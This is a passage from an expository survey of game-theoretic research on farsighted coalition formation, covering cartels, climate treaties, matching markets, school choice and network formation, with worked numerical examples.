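Ray and Vohra argue that static definitions cannot fully capture foresight, at least when one coalition's move affects others. In their examples, each of the hopeful, fearful and path-based definitions fails in at least one case, while a model with a protocol and the two tests gives a sensible answer in every case. This model has more parts, but they consider its idea of equilibrium simpler. Because it agrees with the core in the cases above, they call it "a conceptual generalization rather than an alternative".

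One objection is that predictions may now depend on details of the negotiation that an observer does not know. Suppose two people are bargaining over how to divide 1, neither gets anything until they agree, and δ is 0.9. If whoever rejects an offer makes the next one, as in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.53. The other person accepts the remaining 0.47 because waiting one period to propose would be worth the same amount, 0.9 × 0.53. But if one person always makes the offers, that person gets everything.

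The protocol can also change what a third player should do. Suppose that in the six-state example where players 2 and 3 each want to move first at d, their payoffs at c are 12 each instead of 5. If they are equally likely to move first, they still choose d, which is worth 15 to each, and player 1 should stay at a. If player 2 always moves first, going to d is worth 20 to player 2 and 10 to player 3. Player 2 then prefers d and player 3 prefers c, so going to either state passes both tests. In one equilibrium they go to c, where player 1 gets 10, so player 1 leaves a.

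The static theories have also improved since the survey. Dutta and Vohra's REFS settles the four-state examples without a protocol. It also handles the original six-state example, because the players can share an expectation that player 2 will move first at d, or that player 3 will. The survey's examples therefore do not show that every static definition must fail. But a shared expectation, like a protocol, specifies who moves next at each state. A protocol is an assumption about the negotiation and may reflect a known rule, such as a custom that the largest party tries first to form a government. In a REFS, the expectation is part of the solution, and several expectations may meet the conditions for a REFS.

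Static definitions that count only final payoffs still cannot evaluate the roommates' endless rotation or account for the rise in the temptation to defect from 5 to 8. Real time matters most when states last long enough for their payoffs to count. When they do not, and nobody knows the order of moves, results that hold for a wide range of protocols, such as the one about the core, are more informative than predictions based on a single protocol.

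## What happens when one group's formation changes what others can earn?

A characteristic function does not suit an industry, because a merger between two firms raises the price at which their rivals sell. Theorists instead use a partition function, v(S, π), in which the worth of coalition S also depends on π, the division of all the players into coalitions.

The three-firm cartel is an example. In general, if the price is A − bz when the total quantity is z, and each unit costs c to produce, each of m competing cartels earns

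v(S, π) = (A − c)² / [b(m + 1)²],

however many firms belong to it. In the three-firm example, (A − c)²/b was 144. If we set that quantity to 1, each cartel earns 1/(m + 1)².

A merger reduces m, so it always benefits the firms outside it, but it can hurt the firms that merge. Five separate firms earn 1/36 each. If two merge, they share 1/25, or 1/50 each, while each outsider's profit rises to 1/25.

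Ray and Vohra's survey gives other examples of situations that partition functions can describe, such as customs unions that set tariffs against one another and groups that compete for political office.

### Predicting how the others will regroup

A coalition that thinks of leaving now has to forecast how everyone else will respond, which Ray and Vohra call the prediction problem. In a cartel of all five firms, each earns 1/20, or 0.05. If one firm leaves, its profit depends on the other four:

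| What the other four firms do | Profit of the firm that left | Should it leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Flood the market to drive profits to zero | 0 | No |
| Separate completely | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 | No |
| Stay together | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | Yes |
| Form two pairs | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 | Yes |

Economists have built theories on each of the first three responses. The first is von Neumann and Morgenstern's worst case, under which no group ever has a reason to leave the grand cartel. But the four firms that flooded the market would also wipe out their own profits. Hart and Kurz studied the second and third responses in 1983, and Ray objects that neither is any better justified. For example, if the four firms stay together, they earn 1/36 each, but they could earn 1/32 each by splitting into pairs.

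### Equilibrium binding agreements

Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, derive the other players' response instead of assuming it. They imagine that all the players begin in one negotiating room. A group may leave for a room of its own, but it can never return or join another room. Players in the same room can make binding agreements, while groups in different rooms compete.

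Because groups can only split, one can start with complete separation and work up to coarser structures, as in the earlier labelling procedure. A structure is unstable if some finer structure meets three conditions:

- The finer structure is itself stable.
- One of the groups that leave to bring it about, the "leading perpetrator", does better there.
- If other groups must also leave, the leading perpetrator can count on them. Should any of them stay behind, the resulting structure would be unstable, and one of them would then have a reason to leave and continue the plan.

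The test is simpler for identical players who can transfer payoffs within a coalition, if mergers elsewhere never hurt a coalition. Ray and Vohra prove that one can assume equal shares and ignore the third condition in this case. A structure is then unstable whenever some group could earn more per member in a finer stable structure.

With five firms, there are seven kinds of structure to check:

| Cartel sizes | Profit per firm | Stable? | Reason |
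|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/36 | Yes | No further split is possible |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1/50 in the pair, 1/25 alone | No | A firm in the pair leaves and gets 1/36 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1/32 in a pair, 1/16 alone | Yes | A firm that left a pair would end with 1/36 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1/48 in the three, 1/16 alone | No | A firm in the three gets 1/36 under complete separation |
| 3, 2 | 1/27 in the three, 1/18 in the pair | No | A firm leaves the three and gets 1/16 |
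| 4, 1 | 1/36 in the four, 1/9 alone | No | The four split into pairs and get 1/32 each |
| 5 | 1/20 | No | A firm leaves and gets 1/16 |

Foresight matters most in the third row. A firm that leaves its pair would at first earn 1/25, more than its current 1/32. But the members of the other pair would then earn only 1/50 each, so they would separate too. The first firm would end up with 1/36, so it stays in its pair.

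The grand cartel breaks up because this structure is stable. When one firm leaves, the other four split into pairs, and the lone firm earns 1/16 instead of 1/20. Neither firm in a pair has a reason to split further, so the lone firm keeps its gain. The industry's total profit falls from 1/4 to 3/16.

Ray and Vohra find that the grand cartel is stable with two, three, four or nine firms, but not with five, six, seven or eight. If one of four firms leaves, the others also separate, and its profit falls from 1/16 to 1/25. With nine firms, each earns 1/36 in the grand cartel. A firm that left alone would earn at most 1/49, in a stable structure of three pairs and three single firms. If four firms left together and the other five formed a cartel, the four would still earn 1/36 each and so gain nothing.

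The grand cartel therefore survives when a departure would set off a long series of further splits. Ray and Vohra could not say whether stable and unstable sizes keep alternating beyond nine firms, but they showed that the industry never has to become very fragmented. In an industry of n firms, a group gains by leaving the grand cartel only if 1/(m + 1)² > 1/(4n), or m < 2√n − 1, where m is the resulting number of cartels. If a grand cartel of 100 firms is unstable, for example, there is a stable structure with fewer than 19 cartels.

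### Inefficiency without hidden information

Economists since Ronald Coase have commonly expected people who are fully informed and can make binding agreements to exploit every possible gain. Ray and Vohra's theory contradicts this, and they show that gains can go unexploited even without a coincidence in the payoffs.

In one example, three players can get 3.3 each by cooperating. If one leaves, that player gets 3.7 and the other two get 2.7 each. If all three act alone, each gets 2.6. The grand coalition cannot give all three 3.7, so someone always wants to leave. The remaining two stay together because 2.7 is better than 2.6. This result holds under any sufficiently small change in the payoffs.

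Once the group has split, a different choice of actions would give the lone player 3.9 and the other two 2.9 each. All three would gain, but they can no longer negotiate with one another. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that this is a serious limitation of a model in which groups can only split.

### What if groups can merge again?

Diamantoudi and Xue considered games in which the way the players are grouped determines everyone's payoff, as it does for cartels that share profits equally. They first showed that equilibrium binding agreements can be expressed as a kind of stable set. They then removed the restriction, allowing any coalition to form, and used the farsighted stable set as their solution.

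Their main efficiency result, as Ray and Vohra's survey presents it, applies when the grand coalition is efficient and everyone prefers it to complete separation. The grand coalition is then a farsighted stable set by itself if every other structure, apart from complete separation, has a coalition of two or more in which someone would prefer the grand coalition. That person leaves, others do the same until everyone is alone, and then they all merge.

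The five-firm cartel meets these conditions, because firms in the largest cartel always earn less than they would in the grand cartel. Suppose one firm is alone and earns 1/16, while the others are in two pairs. The chain back to the grand cartel has three moves:

1. A firm earning 1/32 leaves its pair. The lone firm's profit falls to 1/25.
2. A firm in the other pair, now earning 1/50, leaves too. Every firm earns 1/36.
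3. All five firms merge and earn 1/20 each.

Under the earlier rules, the lone firm could keep its 1/16 because the third move was impossible.

Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2010), in *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents*, reach the same conclusion for a broad class of games with identical players. In these games, mergers benefit outsiders, members of smaller coalitions get more than members of larger ones, and the grand coalition produces the highest total payoff.

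But allowing mergers does not guarantee an efficient agreement. The five-firm game also has a farsighted stable set in which firm 1 is alone and the other four form two pairs, in any of the three ways they can be paired. Firm 1 can leave the grand cartel, expecting the others to split into pairs. If firm 1 is in a pair while another firm is alone, firm 1 can leave, after which the other pair breaks up. Firms 2 to 5 then merge and split into pairs, and each earns 1/32, up from 1/36 when all five firms were separate. Each of the other firms has a similar set. With three firms, the grand cartel was the only farsighted stable set.

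Diamantoudi and Xue also found games with no farsighted stable set. In a three-player example that Herings and colleagues reproduce, each pairing gives every player 1 more than it does in the roommate example, so the same cycle arises.

Herings and colleagues propose a weaker solution that always exists. It replaces internal stability with the requirement that the threat of a bad final outcome deter every move out of the set. The set must also be as small as possible. In the three-player example, any two of the three pairings form such a set. However, the weaker solution gives less precise predictions. For the cartel of three firms, one such set contains only the grand cartel and another contains every other state.

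### How many countries will sign a climate treaty?

Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions benefit every country, including those that contribute nothing, so public-goods models describe the basic problem of a climate treaty. The usual explanation for free riding is that people hide how much they value a public good or that contributions are voluntary. In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) instead assume that people are fully informed and can make binding agreements, and treat coalition formation itself as a possible source of inefficiency.

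In an example from their 1997 article, total cuts of y cost y and give each country a benefit of √y. If the largest treaty has s members, they choose cuts of s²/4, and nobody else contributes. If the members share the cost equally, each gains s/4 after costs, while each outsider gains s/2.

Seven countries would gain 1.75 each if all of them signed. Whether one should stay out depends on what it expects from the others:

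- *The other six abandon the treaty.* The country that stays out gains at most 0.5, so it signs. Under this assumption, a treaty that includes everyone is stable for any number of countries.
- *The other six keep the treaty.* The outsider gains 3, so it stays out. Under this assumption, a treaty with more than two countries never includes everyone.
- *The others respond as in an equilibrium binding agreement.* The treaty shrinks to four members, who gain 1 each, while three outsiders gain 2 each. The outsiders gain more than 1.75, so the full treaty fails. Total cuts fall from 12.25 to 4.

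A treaty of four lasts because if one country left, the treaty would shrink to two members, and the country that left would get 1 as an outsider, the same as it gets as a member. With eight countries, full cooperation gives each country 2. A country that left would expect the treaty to shrink to four members, which would also give it 2, so it has no reason to leave. Ray and Vohra prove that in this example the treaty includes every country only if the number of countries is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

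If countries can rejoin, the full treaty of seven is also a farsighted stable set by itself. The four members can abandon their treaty one after another until cuts nearly disappear, which gives the three outsiders a reason to sign. But the members must accept the damage in the meantime.

These numbers come from a model with identical countries and a single decision about how much to cut emissions. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* uses an integrated assessment model, which represents the economy and the climate together, to work out how many coalitions farsighted countries form and how many countries sign each agreement. Certain types of difference between countries do not change either number.

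### When does free bargaining produce an efficient outcome?

In their survey, Ray and Vohra compare permanent agreements with agreements that the parties can later change. They find two sources of inefficiency, one of which can arise even when coalitions do not affect one another.

Suppose three players can earn 1.1 together, any pair can earn 1, and a player alone earns nothing. Someone who organizes a coalition has to offer the other members enough that they agree to join. If the organizer must share everything equally, they get 0.5 in a pair and only 0.37 in the full group, so they leave one player out, and the three players earn 0.1 less in total than they could. If the organizer must share only a fraction k of the total equally and can keep the rest, the full group forms when k is below about 0.43.

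A theorem in the survey generalizes this point to permanent agreements in games without external effects. If players are patient and whoever rejects an offer has some chance of making the next one, the grand coalition is certain to form immediately only if its worth per member is at least as high as that of every smaller coalition. A game can have a nonempty core without meeting this condition. Suppose three players can earn 1.2 together, players 1 and 2 can earn 1 as a pair, and no other coalition earns anything. Then (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) is in the core, but the full group earns only 0.4 per member, compared with 0.5 for the pair.

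External effects make efficiency harder still. Montero shows that coalitions may form inefficiently even if any set of them would profit from merging.

Renegotiation solves the first problem. In the game with worths of 1.1 and 1, two players can form a pair and then invite the third. Nobody can change the pair's existing agreement without their consent, so they can safely negotiate over the extra 0.1. The final outcome is efficient, although the players lose something while the third is still outside.

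According to the survey, when one group's formation doesn't affect what others can earn, renegotiation always settles down, but the players may end up earning less than they could. Suppose four players can earn 3 together, while players 1 and 2 can earn 1 as a pair, as can players 3 and 4. They may stay in the two pairs forever if anyone who rejects an offer demands the entire extra 1, because then nobody gains by making a proposal. For games with deterministic strategies and finitely many states, Hyndman and Ray ruled out such outcomes by assuming that players are "benign", meaning that they prefer others to do better when their own payoff is the same either way.

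With external effects, even renegotiation may fail. In the survey's "failed partnership" example, players 1 and 2 are partners who get 5 each, and player 3 gets nothing. If they dissolved the partnership, each of the three would get 6. But players 2 and 3 would then form their own partnership and get 10 each, leaving player 1 with nothing. A patient player 1 therefore refuses to dissolve the partnership, even though doing so would immediately make everyone better off.

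A payment in advance would solve this problem, since players 2 and 3 could compensate player 1. But advance payments can create inefficiency. Suppose three players get 6 each if all stay separate, but if two form a partnership, they get 5 each and the outsider gets nothing. A partnership lowers everyone's payoff, yet two players may form one because the outsider will pay them to end it, and after the payment they can do it again. Gomes and Jehiel showed that when each player is equally likely to make the next proposal, and strategies depend only on the current state, complete separation can never last in such a game.

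Temporary agreements offer less protection than renegotiable ones, because a player can leave when the agreement expires. In the earlier public-goods example, a player who leaves gets 16 instead of 12, then 6 while everyone is separate, until cooperation resumes. Patient players therefore keep cooperating. If the player who leaves gets 19 rather than 16, the gain exceeds the later loss, as it did for the defector with the stronger temptation in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the survey's protocol, the players then cycle endlessly between full cooperation, a pair and complete separation, and average about 9.67 each.

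A renegotiable agreement prevents this cycle because nobody can leave the grand coalition without the others' consent. More generally, renegotiation eventually leads to an efficient outcome if strategies depend only on the current state and the grand coalition can always give everyone at least as much as any other structure does. The failed partnership does not meet the second condition, since the three players earn nothing as a single group. They could meet it if they were able to sign a contract that kept them separate and prohibited players 2 and 3 from forming a partnership later.

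## What does foresight change in matching, club membership and networks?

In many groups, such as clubs, marriages and co-authorships, the members have nothing to divide, and what each person gets depends only on who has joined with whom. This removes two difficulties from the earlier theories. First, a coalition that moves cannot give outsiders whatever payoffs suit its plans, because payoffs change only when the groups or links change. Second, when someone leaves a group, the theory has to specify whether the others stay together, but not how they share what they can still secure.

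Foresight changes less in these settings than in the cartel or the veto game. If both sides of a matching market look ahead, every stable matching remains stable. Foresight changes the predictions more in school choice, where schools follow fixed rules, and in networks, where a link between two people can hurt a third.

### Choosing a club

A game is hedonic if each player cares only about who is in their own group. A state is then a partition of the players into groups. Diamantoudi and Xue (2003), in *Farsighted stability in hedonic games*, argued that the core and three other standard solutions for these games may treat players as myopic. They showed that when preferences are strict, so that nobody is indifferent between two groups, each core partition farsightedly dominates every other partition and is therefore a farsighted stable set by itself.

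In the chain to a core partition, as in the chain to a separable division, groups first break up and players then regroup. Any group of two or more outside the core partition has at least one member who prefers the core partition, because otherwise the whole group would have an objection to it. Such members leave one by one, and the players who are then alone form their core groups.

Foresight therefore never overturns a core partition. It also does not help to choose between several of them, since each dominates the others.

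A game has only one core partition if it has the top-coalition property, which means that any set of players contains a group that is the favorite of all its members. For example, suppose four tennis players of different strengths form doubles pairs, and each wants the strongest possible partner. The two strongest choose each other, which leaves the other two to form a pair.

The two strongest players have no reason to move, and nobody else can separate them. The other two could do better only with one of the strongest, so they stay together too. No farsighted objection leads away from this partition, and a farsighted objection leads to it from every other partition, so the only farsighted stable set contains this partition alone. *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents* reports that Diamantoudi and Xue proved the same result for all hedonic games with strict preferences and the top-coalition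 property. The largest consistent set also contains only this partition.

### Finding a partner

In the marriage problem, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, each man ranks the women, each woman ranks the men, and anyone may stay single. A matching is stable if nobody would rather be single than keep their partner, and no man and woman prefer each other to what they have now. If any coalition has an objection to a matching, some individual or man-woman pair within it has one too, so the stable matchings are exactly the core. Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists.

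Mauleon, Vannetelbosch and Vergote added foresight to two-sided matching in *von Neumann-Morgenstern farsightedly stable sets in two-sided matching* (2011). In their model, two people must both agree to become a couple, but either can leave, and the other is then single. If preferences are strict, a set of matchings is a farsighted stable set exactly when it consists of one stable matching.

One of their examples has two men and two women, all of whom prefer any partner to being single:

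| Person | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | Woman 1 | Woman 2 |
| Man 2 | Woman 1 | Woman 2 |
| Woman 1 | Man 1 | Man 2 |
| Woman 2 | Man 2 | Man 1 |

The only stable matching pairs man 1 with woman 1 and man 2 with woman 2. Suppose the couples are the other way round, with man 1 and woman 2 together and man 2 and woman 1 together. This chain leads to the stable matching:

1. Man 1 and woman 1 leave their partners for each other. Both get their first choice.
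2. Man 2 and woman 2 are now single, so they form a couple.

Man 2 ends up worse off than he began. He would have refused to move directly to the stable matching with the other three, and no smaller group can make that move in one step. The classical stable set therefore contains both matchings, while the farsighted stable set contains only the stable matching.

In 2007, Lars Ehlers studied classical stable sets under a rule that lets a coalition pair its own members with each other and also choose everyone else's partners. Under this rule, man 1 and woman 1 could move directly to the stable matching, so the classical stable set would contain only that matching. The rule resembles the old convention for imputations, in which a moving coalition also chose the outsiders' payoffs.

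### Why only stable matchings survive

Mauleon and colleagues found a simple test for whether one matching farsightedly dominates another. If nobody in matching x would rather be single, then x dominates matching y exactly when no couple in y both prefer y to x.

Such a couple would never separate, so no chain could lead from y to x. If there is no such couple, two moves lead from y to x. First, everyone who would do better at x leaves their current partner. Then the new couples in x form. Some people may have preferred to keep their old partner, but that partner has just left them, and they prefer their partner at x to being single.

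A stable matching passes this test against every other matching, so it is a farsighted stable set by itself. No other set qualifies:

- *One unstable matching.* If someone prefers being single, or two people prefer each other, they can leave and will never take part in a chain back. External stability fails.
- *A stable matching and anything else.* The stable matching dominates the rest of the set, so internal stability fails.
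- *Several unstable matchings.* Let x be one of them, and suppose some of the couples who object to x get together. The set must contain a matching y that dominates the result. If y includes none of the couples who object to x, then x dominates y, provided that nobody in x would rather be single. If y does include some of them, those couples can form first, and y dominates x. Internal stability fails either way. (A separate argument covers the case where someone in x would rather be single.)

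Konishi and Ray had already linked the core to processes that always end at one state. The theorem also rules out sets with several matchings.

The largest consistent set is less precise and can include an unstable matching, as it does in another of Mauleon and colleagues' examples, with three men and three women. In that matching, a man and a woman could both gain at first by leaving their partners for each other, but the man is deterred because he might end up with his original partner again.

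### When there are several stable matchings

Suppose man 1 prefers woman 1 and man 2 prefers woman 2, but woman 1 prefers man 2 and woman 2 prefers man 1. Two matchings are stable, meaning that neither faces an ordinary objection. One gives both men their first choice, and the other gives both women theirs.

With foresight, the women can leave the first matching and become single. The men are then single too, and they agree to the matching the women prefer. The men can use the same tactic to return to the first matching. Each matching therefore dominates the other, and each is a farsighted stable set by itself.

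Mauleon and colleagues ask why a matching should count as stable when another stable matching dominates it. They answer that each farsighted stable set represents a separate standard of behavior. If everyone expects to return to the first matching, a woman who leaves it makes no lasting gain. This answer is consistent but, like the core, it leaves open which matching people will expect. Foresight can favor one side if only that side has it. *Matching with Myopic and Farsighted Players*, a 2017 draft, shows that when all the women look ahead, the stable matching they like best is a stable set by itself.

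### Hospitals and couples

The theorem extends to hospitals that each hire several doctors, as long as a hospital that wants a doctor still wants that doctor when another candidate drops out. The surviving matchings are then those in the strong core, where no group can make one member better off without making another worse off.

When doctors apply as couples, each cares where the other works, so a stable matching may not exist even with myopic players. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* examines a market with two couples, three hospitals with one job each, and only one stable matching. Ordinary objections can cycle through three other matchings without ever reaching the stable one.

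Farsighted players can move from these three matchings to the stable one. In one of the three, the first couple has its favorite pair of jobs, but one hospital employs the partner it likes less. The hospital dismisses that partner in the hope of hiring the other, who is its first choice. The couple finds having only one job unacceptable, so it agrees to the stable matching, its second choice. Similar chains of moves lead there from every other matching, and the stable matching is the only farsighted stable set.

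Some markets with no stable matching still have a farsighted stable set containing several matchings, so foresight yields a prediction where the core yields none. Other markets have neither a stable matching nor a farsighted stable set of this kind.

### Roommates and houses

In a roommate market, anyone can share with anyone else. *Farsighted Stability for Roommate Markets* (Klaus, Klijn and Walzl, 2011) shows that the test for dominance in the marriage problem also works here. A single matching is again a farsighted stable set exactly when it is stable. But a roommate market may have no stable matching, as in the earlier three-person example, and some markets have a farsighted stable set with several matchings.

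In the housing market of Shapley and Herbert Scarf, each person owns one house and can trade it for another. A procedure called top trading cycles determines the trades. Each person points to the owner of their favorite house, who may be themselves. At least one cycle always forms. Everyone in a cycle takes their favorite house and leaves, and the others repeat the procedure with the remaining houses. With strict preferences, the result is the only allocation that market prices could support.

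This outcome is also farsightedly stable. Klaus, Klijn and Walzl (2010) report in *Farsighted House Allocation* that Ryo Kawasaki proved that the allocations that market prices can support form the unique stable set under one farsighted version of an objection. In *Limited Farsightedness in Priority‐Based Matching*, Atay, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2025) find that the top trading cycles outcome is the unique stable set when owners look only a limited number of steps ahead.

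### Which school assignment lasts?

Schools often rank students by rules set in law, such as giving priority to those who live nearby. Two well-known procedures assign places:

- *Deferred acceptance.* Students apply to their favorite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects those it has no room for, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until there are no more rejections.
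- *Top trading cycles.* Each student points to their favorite school with a free place, and each such school points to the remaining student with the highest priority. Students in a cycle take the places they point to, and the others repeat the procedure.

A student has justified envy if a school they prefer to their own has admitted someone with lower priority. Deferred acceptance never leads to justified envy, but it may leave students with possible exchanges that would benefit some of them and hurt none. Top trading cycles leaves no such exchanges, though some students may have justified envy.

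Atay, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2025), in *School choice with farsighted students*, ask which assignment lasts if students look ahead and can keep changing schools. The schools do not look ahead. They accept any student on their list if they have room, and a full school replaces a student only with one who has higher priority. Their 2022 working version gives an example with four students, two places at school A, and one place each at schools B and C.

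| Student | Preferences | Priority at A | Priority at B | Deferred acceptance | Top trading cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1st | 1st | A | A |
| 2 | A, B, C | 4th | 2nd | B | A |
| 3 | B, A, C | 2nd | 4th | A | B |
| 4 | A, C, B | 3rd | 3rd | C | C |

Top trading cycles lets students 2 and 3 exchange priorities, so both get their first choice. But student 4 prefers A to C and has higher priority at A than student 2. A myopic student 4 would therefore take student 2's place, and the assignment would be unstable.

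A farsighted student 4 has to consider what could happen next:

1. Student 2, who now has no school, takes student 3's place at B.
2. Student 3 takes student 4's place at A.
3. Students 2 and 3 both give up their places.
4. Student 2 joins A and student 3 joins B.
5. Student 4 joins C.

Student 4 is back at C. In the third step, students 2 and 3 have to create vacancies because A would not accept student 2 in direct exchange for student 3, who has higher priority. Student 4 could claim the vacancy at A first, but students 2 and 3 could then force student 4 out again in the same way. Atay and colleagues note that their result holds even under absolute maximality, which requires that nobody have a better move available.

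They prove that the top trading cycles assignment is always a farsighted stable set by itself. The deferred acceptance assignment may not belong to any farsighted stable set. In the example, students 2 and 3 can leave the deferred acceptance assignment and exchange places, but no chain leads back to it from the top trading cycles assignment because no student would gain. A farsighted stable set that contained the deferred acceptance assignment would therefore need a third assignment that dominates the top trading cycles assignment. Every candidate for this third assignment gives student 4 a place at A, and a chain leads from each candidate to the deferred acceptance assignment. Internal stability forbids such a chain between two members of the set.

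This is consistent with the theorem about hospitals, even though deferred acceptance produces a stable matching, because hospitals look ahead and can start a chain. A farsighted employer in school A's position could dismiss student 2 in the hope of getting student 3 back. In school choice, only the students plan ahead, so nobody has both the power and the wish to restore the deferred acceptance assignment.

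An assignment can be efficient and still belong to no farsighted stable set. A third procedure, the Boston mechanism, produces such an assignment in the example. Schools make their acceptances final in each round, and students 1 and 4 get places at A, student 3 gets B and student 2 gets C. No other assignment would help one student without hurting another.

Atay and colleagues suggest that foresight may decide the choice in favor of top trading cycles. Their argument is weaker where a school district assigns places once and allows few transfers, because students then cannot carry out the chain.

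### Who links with whom?

In a network, players form links in pairs, and one player's payoff may depend on links between others. The standard myopic solution is pairwise stability, from a 1996 article by Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky. A network is pairwise stable under two conditions:

- No player would gain by cutting one of their own links.
- No two unlinked players could form a link that made one of them better off and the other no worse off.

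Jackson and Wolinsky's model of co-authors shows how foresight can change the prediction. Each researcher divides their time equally among their projects, and each project has two authors. If researcher i has nᵢ projects, a project with researcher j is worth

1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ + 1/(nᵢnⱼ)

to each of them. The last term represents the benefit of working together, which shrinks as either author becomes busier. With three researchers, the payoffs are:

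| Links | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 with 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 with 2, and 1 with 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All three pairs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Only the complete network, in which all three pairs work together, is pairwise stable. If only researchers 1 and 2 work together, researcher 1 can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by starting a second project with researcher 3. Researchers 2 and 3 then gain by starting a project together. Researchers 1 and 2 both end up with 2.5, less than the 3 they started with.

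To add foresight, suppose the network changes by one link at a time. Both players must prefer the final network to the current one when they add a link, while one player's preference is enough to cut it. Researcher 1 now refuses the second project because researchers 2 and 3 would respond with their own. The labelling procedure from earlier gives a complete answer:

- *The complete network* is admissible because no farsighted objection leads away from it. A researcher who cut a link would drop to 2, and no chain of moves would leave that researcher with more than 2.5.
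- *A network with two links* is inadmissible because the two unlinked researchers both gain by completing it.
- *A network with one link* is admissible because every farsighted objection to it leads to a network with two links.
- *The empty network* is inadmissible because any two researchers can gain by forming a link.

The unique farsighted stable set therefore contains the complete network and the three networks with a single link. Foresight lets two researchers keep their partnership exclusive, which benefits them and leaves the third with nothing. The researchers' total payoff is highest, at 8, with two links, but neither myopic nor farsighted researchers stay in that network.

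### Two farsighted solutions for networks

Like other games, network games may have no farsighted stable set. Page, Wooders and Kamat, in *Networks and Farsighted Stability*, therefore adapted Chwe's largest consistent set. They represent the problem as a "supernetwork", in which each point is a possible network and the arrows show which changes the rules allow and which the players prefer. Links within each network have a direction, so the theory can distinguish a link from player 1 to player 2 from the reverse link. Page and colleagues prove that every supernetwork contains at least one farsightedly consistent network. In the co-author example above, the largest consistent set is the same as the farsighted stable set. The exclusive pairs stay in place because a cautious researcher 1 has good reason to fear the complete network.

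In *Farsightedly stable networks* (2009), Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch took the approach they later applied to coalitions. A pairwise farsightedly stable set must satisfy external stability, but instead of internal stability it requires only that the risk of ending no better off deter every move out of the set. It must also be as small as possible.

At least one such set always exists, but there may be several. In the co-author example, the four networks in the farsighted stable set form one such set. The complete network and any two of the three two-link networks form another. These two-link networks are poor predictions, because the two researchers who are not linked to each other would immediately add the missing link. They can still belong to the set because the risk has to deter only moves that lead out of it, and adding that link leads to the complete network, which is in the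 set.

Herings and colleagues show that when one network is better for everyone than all the others, the solution selects only that network, while pairwise stability may allow others too. For example, suppose each of three players has a payoff of −1 per link until all three links exist, when each has a payoff of 3. The empty network is pairwise stable because adding the first link would lower both players' payoffs from 0 to −1. Farsighted players accept that temporary loss to reach the complete network, which is the only one the solution selects.

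## How far ahead do people look?

Most farsighted theories assume that players can trace a chain of moves of any length. *How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation* (Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues, 2014) points out that even five people can form networks of 34 different shapes. If we also count who holds which position, there are 1,024 networks, and a fully farsighted player would have to consider the routes between all of them. Some theorists therefore study people who look only a few steps ahead, or groups in which only some people look ahead. Laboratory experiments suggest that many people look beyond their own next move, but usually not far beyond it.

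### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Stability of Networks under Limited Farsightedness*, let players foresee chains of at most K moves. The published version, *Stability of networks under horizon-K farsightedness*, calls the solution a horizon-K farsighted set. It is a set of networks with three properties:

- *Deterrence.* Any move out of the set might lead to a network that leaves one of the movers worse off, or none of them better off. If players can reach that network in fewer than K steps, counting the move itself, it must belong to the set. If it takes exactly K steps, it need not belong, because the players cannot see what would happen next.
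- *External stability.* From every network outside the set, a series of farsighted objections, each with at most K moves, leads into the set.
- *Minimality.* No smaller set inside it has the first two properties.

At least one such set exists for every K. When K is 1, there is exactly one, made up of the pairwise stable networks and any networks among which myopic players would cycle forever.

An investment game shows how the prediction can change with K. As in the earlier three-player example, players benefit only once everyone has linked with everyone else. Each link lowers both of its players' payoffs by 1, and each of the n players receives n when the network is complete. The complete network has n(n − 1)/2 links. If K is smaller than that number, the solution contains both the empty and the complete network; otherwise it contains only the complete network. To rule out the empty network,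 four players must look at least 6 steps ahead, and ten players at least 45.

Other games require much less foresight. In *Horizon-K Farsightedness in Criminal Networks*, Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch model links between n criminals and find that the complete network is a horizon-K farsighted set by itself whenever K is at least n − 1, so for ten criminals, nine steps of foresight are enough.

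Looking further ahead can also make a stable network unstable and then stable again. In an example with three players, the payoffs are (4, 4, 4) if only players 1 and 2 have a link, (5, 1, 1) if nobody has one, and (1, 3, 3) if only players 2 and 3 have one. Player 1 is tempted to cut the link with player 2 and get 5. Whether the (4, 4, 4) network is stable by itself depends on K:

- *K = 2.* It is stable. Player 1 fears that players 2 and 3 will then form a link, which would leave player 1 with 1.
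- *K = 3.* It is not stable. Players can now see beyond the link between players 2 and 3, so that threat counts only if the resulting network belongs to the set, which it does not.
- *K = 4 or more.* It is stable again. Player 1 can foresee three further moves that lead back to the original network, so cutting the link gains nothing.

Limiting foresight can also change predictions about an industry. In *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation*, Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2022) study firms that form research partnerships. The prediction under full foresight was two groups, with three quarters of the firms in the larger one. That network fails the deterrence test when foresight is limited, while two groups of nearly equal size are stable for every K of at least 2.

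### When only some people look ahead

In a horizon-K set, everyone looks equally far ahead. *Matching with Myopic and Farsighted Players* instead divides people into two types. In a chain of moves, a farsighted person compares the current matching with the final one, and a myopic person compares it with the next one. A myopic-farsighted stable set satisfies the usual conditions of internal and external stability for these chains.

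The market described earlier has two stable matchings, one that both men prefer and one that both women prefer. When everyone looks ahead, either side can bring about the matching it prefers by first becoming single.

If only the women look ahead, they can still use this tactic, but the men cannot, because a myopic man will not leave a partner to be single. The women's preferred matching is therefore the only stable set.

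If all the men are myopic and each man's first choice is a farsighted woman, the stable matching that the women like best is a stable set by itself, even when some of the women are myopic. But *Matching with Myopic and Farsighted Players* also gives examples with a mixture of types in which a matching outside the core forms a stable set.

### Why many experiments cannot settle the question

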